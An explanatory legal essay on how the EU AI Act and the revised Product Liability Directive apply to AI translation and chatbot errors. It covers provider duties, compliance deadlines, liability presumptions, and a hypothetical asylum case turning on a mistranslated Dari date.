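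Read literally, Article 9 requires a provider to evaluate the risks of misuse but to take measures only against the risks of intended use. A recital in the Act's preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them, fills this gap by calling for measures against foreseeable misuse as well. But the same recital adds that a provider need not give the system extra training for this purpose. This is a large exemption for language models, because training is one of the main ways to make them express doubt or decline requests.

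Under Article 13, the instructions given to deployers must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, and any foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also report how well the system works for particular groups. This is roughly a legally required model card. The provider of a high-risk translation system would struggle to justify giving one average score for Spanish and Somali in its instructions.

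Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Being aware of the tendency to trust software too readily is a weak safeguard in translation. An officer may know she has this tendency, but she can't check a translation from Pashto if she can't read Pashto. The doctors in the Chinese discharge-sheet experiment were suspicious of the software, but many still approved dangerous sentences. To give an officer real oversight, the provider would have to mark doubtful words and the deployer would have to give her access to a human translator.

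### Who becomes the provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties by changing what a system is for. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists the triggers in Article 25 as tick boxes: putting a different name or trademark on the system, modifying its intended purpose, or substantially modifying the system. A change of purpose counts when it turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is.

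In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, warns of a "massive time bomb": a company could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. Suppose Microsoft's use policy forbids using its assistant Copilot to filter job applications, and someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. If that made the company a provider, it would have to manage the system's risks, produce technical documentation and complete a formal assessment for software whose inner workings it has never seen.

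The rule still makes some sense, because the employer knows what it is doing with the CVs and Microsoft does not. It would be harsh to make Microsoft meet every high-risk duty for a use it had forbidden, but the applicants would be unprotected if nobody had to meet those duties. Scannell's worry applies most to small companies, which can neither test a model properly nor persuade its builder to help.

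The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July 2026, addresses part of this worry. The original provider must now tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give it technical access for testing. Authorities can fine a provider that refuses. But the original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms is probably enough, and cautious providers will include it. OpenAI's warning against high-risk uses of Whisper had no such legal effect, but under Article 25 a similar sentence exempts the provider from helping those who ignore it.

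### General-purpose models and a new ban

Separate rules apply to the models behind general chatbots. Their builders must document them, tell companies that build on them about the models' abilities, limits and acceptable uses, respect copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Builders of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm. This duty does not cover a wrongly refused asylum claim, however serious it is for the applicant.

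Annex III also omits many uses that caused trouble in earlier cases, such as translating a discharge sheet, answering a question about a senator or comforting a distressed teenager. A hospital's software could still be high-risk if it counts as a medical device. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* advises that, for regulated products of that kind, either a system's stated purpose or its realistic failure modes can make it high-risk. Classification under Annex III depends much more on purpose, which gives builders a reason to describe their systems' purposes modestly.

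The 2026 amendments add a stricter rule that is not limited to high-risk systems. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers systems for which such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, if the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent it, "taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse", and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

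This is close to the duty that Jane Doe wants American courts to impose on OpenAI, since it covers deliberate misuse and requires a response to reports. It would be hard to extend to translation. Images of this kind are nearly always harmful, so blocking them loses little of value, but a ban on translation systems that could foreseeably mislead someone would ban every one.

### Which dates apply

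The European Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025. It wanted to delay the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were late. The final law sets fixed dates for those duties.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Original bans, and the duty to support staff in learning about AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most remaining rules, including telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
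| Ban on intimate images; marking of AI-generated content by systems released before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including asylum (originally 2 August 2026) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) | 2 August 2028 |
| Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

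The dates for general-purpose models come from answers published by the European Commission (2025) and, for the older models, from a later Commission page. Both also give dates for high-risk systems that the amendments have replaced, so anyone who relies on an older guide may prepare for the wrong deadline.

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start to apply to it is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 regardless. Lawmakers also softened the duty on AI literacy, which covers all deployers, not just those with high-risk systems. An employer must now take measures to support its staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level.

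Businesses that found the Act too heavy therefore won substantial concessions. In the amending regulation, lawmakers accept that late standards made compliance a heavier burden than they had expected, and they promise relief "without reducing the level of protection". There was a case for waiting, because companies cannot follow standards that do not exist. But the delay does reduce protection, since people affected by high-risk systems will go without these protections for 16 months longer for the uses in Annex III and 12 months longer for regulated products.

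### When software is a defective product

The Product Liability Directive covers far more software than the AI Act's high-risk rules. It replaces a 1985 law that made manufacturers liable for defective goods even if they had been careful. The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or through a remote service, and counts the maker of an AI system as a manufacturer. In California, the families suing OpenAI still have to persuade the court that its software is a product.

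However, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The builder of a translation system could argue that a mistranslation is also wrong information. The better view is probably that the injured person's complaint is about how a program works, not what an author wrote, but no court has yet decided this under the new text.

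A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use", which includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The Directive's examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. A warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. This weakens the defence that anyone who read a chatbot's disclaimer knew not to trust the chatbot, at least where the harm is physical.

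Foreseeable use covers only "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", so a stalker's reports or a fraudster's letters would probably fall outside it. The AI Act's definition of misuse is not limited to lawful behaviour. If a product is defective, someone else's crime does not reduce the maker's liability to the person harmed. The injured person's own carelessness, such as failing to install a safety update, can reduce it.

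A builder is not liable for every error, even though liability does not require fault. People may not be entitled to expect a free app to be right about every idiom, and the release of a better product does not prove that the earlier one was defective. A builder can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence fails if an ordinary test in the right language would have revealed the mistake.

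Contract terms cannot take away an injured person's claim. A statement such as "not for medical use" may affect what safety people can expect, but it does not by itself decide the claim, although it can be decisive under Article 25 of the AI Act.

The new rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in the free part too. In a case like Whisper, a patient could therefore sue the maker of the scribe without first proving which layer had invented the sentence. It is less clear whether a large AI company's free release falls outside commercial activity. Whisper itself is too old to raise the question, since the new rules cover only products placed on the market after they start to apply.

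### Proof and damage

Suppose a patient's app turns "half a tablet" into "two tablets" and she ends up in hospital. She has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage, and that one caused the other. Proving this about a neural network could be ruinously expensive, so the Directive helps her in several ways:

- If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the builder to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the builder doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect.
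- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. A missing log counts when the law requires one.
- If the damage is typical of the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works.

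The builder can rebut each of these presumptions. Still, the patient would not need evidence of what a careful company would have done. Mark Walters lost in Georgia partly because he had no such evidence. If the app's builder breaches its safety duties under the AI Act, the patient may also be able to use that breach to have the app presumed defective.

The law covers only death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not count on their own. The patient therefore has a good claim, but a tenant who loses money over a mistranslated lease has none under this law. Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal also has no claim under it, unless the accusation makes them ill.

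### National law on the eve of the deadline

A directive requires governments to pass national laws. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the deadline as 9 December 2026. Austria will evidently miss it. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that consultation on an Austrian draft closed on 12 November and that the government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

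Austria's delay matters because people generally cannot rely directly on a directive in a claim against a private company. Until Austria passes its new law, its courts have to apply the old statute and interpret it in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. Courts may be able to treat an app as a product this way, but they would find it hard to read a new presumption into a statute that lacks one. Someone who loses a claim because of the delay might be able to sue the Austrian state.

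Januschewsky, who builds apps, thinks product liability matters more to small software firms than the AI Act does. He is probably right, since few of these firms make high-risk systems but nearly all make products. The objection that European rules are too heavy may therefore be stronger for product liability than for the AI Act, although a firm that has hurt nobody owes nothing under the Directive.

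### An asylum office and a wrong year

The two laws work poorly together when a public authority uses a general chatbot. Suppose that in January 2028 an asylum office starts using one to translate applicants' written statements. Farid, an Afghan, writes in Dari that armed men came for him in the autumn of 1400. In the solar calendar he uses, that is the autumn of 2021, just after the Taliban took Kabul. The chatbot translates the date as "autumn 2020". At his interview, Farid gives the right year through a human interpreter. The officer treats the difference as a contradiction and refuses his claim, much as American officials reportedly did over mistranslated files.

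Annex III covers systems that help authorities examine asylum applications, so this looks like a high-risk use. But the Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk and performs only a preparatory task. The office would certainly cite Recital 53, which, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, includes "AI systems used for translation of initial documents" among its examples.

The recital should not settle Farid's case. It explains that preparatory tasks are exempt because they have very little effect on the assessment that follows. That is true when software translates a cover letter for a clerk to file, but Farid's statement is the main evidence, and the officer refused him because of one number in it. The exemption also covers only systems that do not materially influence a decision, and a recital cannot override the article it explains. Until a court or regulator rules on this,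 though, an office has an official-looking reason to treat the whole job as harmless.

Much depends on the answer:

| | If the translation is merely preparatory | If it is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's builder | General duties for its model and chatbot, but none specific to asylum | The same, plus help for the office unless its terms clearly exclude high-risk use |
| Asylum office | Support staff in learning about AI | Become the provider: manage risks, test, document and design oversight. As deployer, also keep logs and tell applicants that it uses AI |
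| Farid | Appeal the refusal | Appeal, and obtain an explanation of the part AI played |

Under the preparatory reading, it is also unclear whether anyone has to document why the system is not high-risk. The Act, in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, places that duty on a provider that thinks its Annex III system is not high-risk. But the builder never intended its chatbot for asylum work, and the office becomes a provider only if the use is high-risk. If neither has to document the assessment, Farid's lawyer would have no record to request.

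The timing could also leave Farid without protection. If the office had started in November 2027, it could argue that it had until August 2030 to comply. But the system's builder would probably replace the underlying model well before then, and a significant design change ends the grace period early.

The Act's rules on marking AI-generated text may not help either. They exempt tools that do not substantially alter the meaning of the user's input, and a translation tool is supposed to preserve that meaning. A judge hearing Farid's appeal might see nothing on the page to suggest that software wrote it.

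Even if the office breaks every duty in the right-hand column, the AI Act does not give Farid compensation. He can complain to the supervising authority, which may investigate. Each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies. His best remedy is the appeal, where he can ask for the Dari original and have someone convert the date, but this works only if he or his lawyer suspects the translation.

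Farid could claim from the chatbot's builder under the Product Liability Directive even though he never used the chatbot, because the Directive protects anyone injured by a defective product. But the kinds of damage it lists do not include the refusal or his legal fees. He would have a claim if the refusal caused a recognised psychiatric illness, or if the state deported him and someone then hurt him. In either case, the builder would argue that the translation was information and not a product. It might also argue that the office's use of the chatbot was unlawful and therefore not foreseeable under the Directive. The office's failure to check the date would not reduce the builder's liability, provided Farid could show that the mistranslation was a defect and had caused the injury.

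The Directive probably doesn't cover the office, since the office didn't alter the software and deciding asylum claims is not a commercial activity. So the office may have the duties under the AI Act even though any liability under the Directive falls on the builder. To get compensation from the office, Farid would have to rely on national law on state liability, which often requires proof of fault.

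In 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a law for fault-based claims. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a breach of duty had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new attempt.

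Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament disagrees about whether to make a new AI liability law. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Product liability already covers exploding chargers, so a new law would be more useful for someone in Farid's position, who has lost his claim to protection because of a wrong year and has no injury that the Directive recognises.
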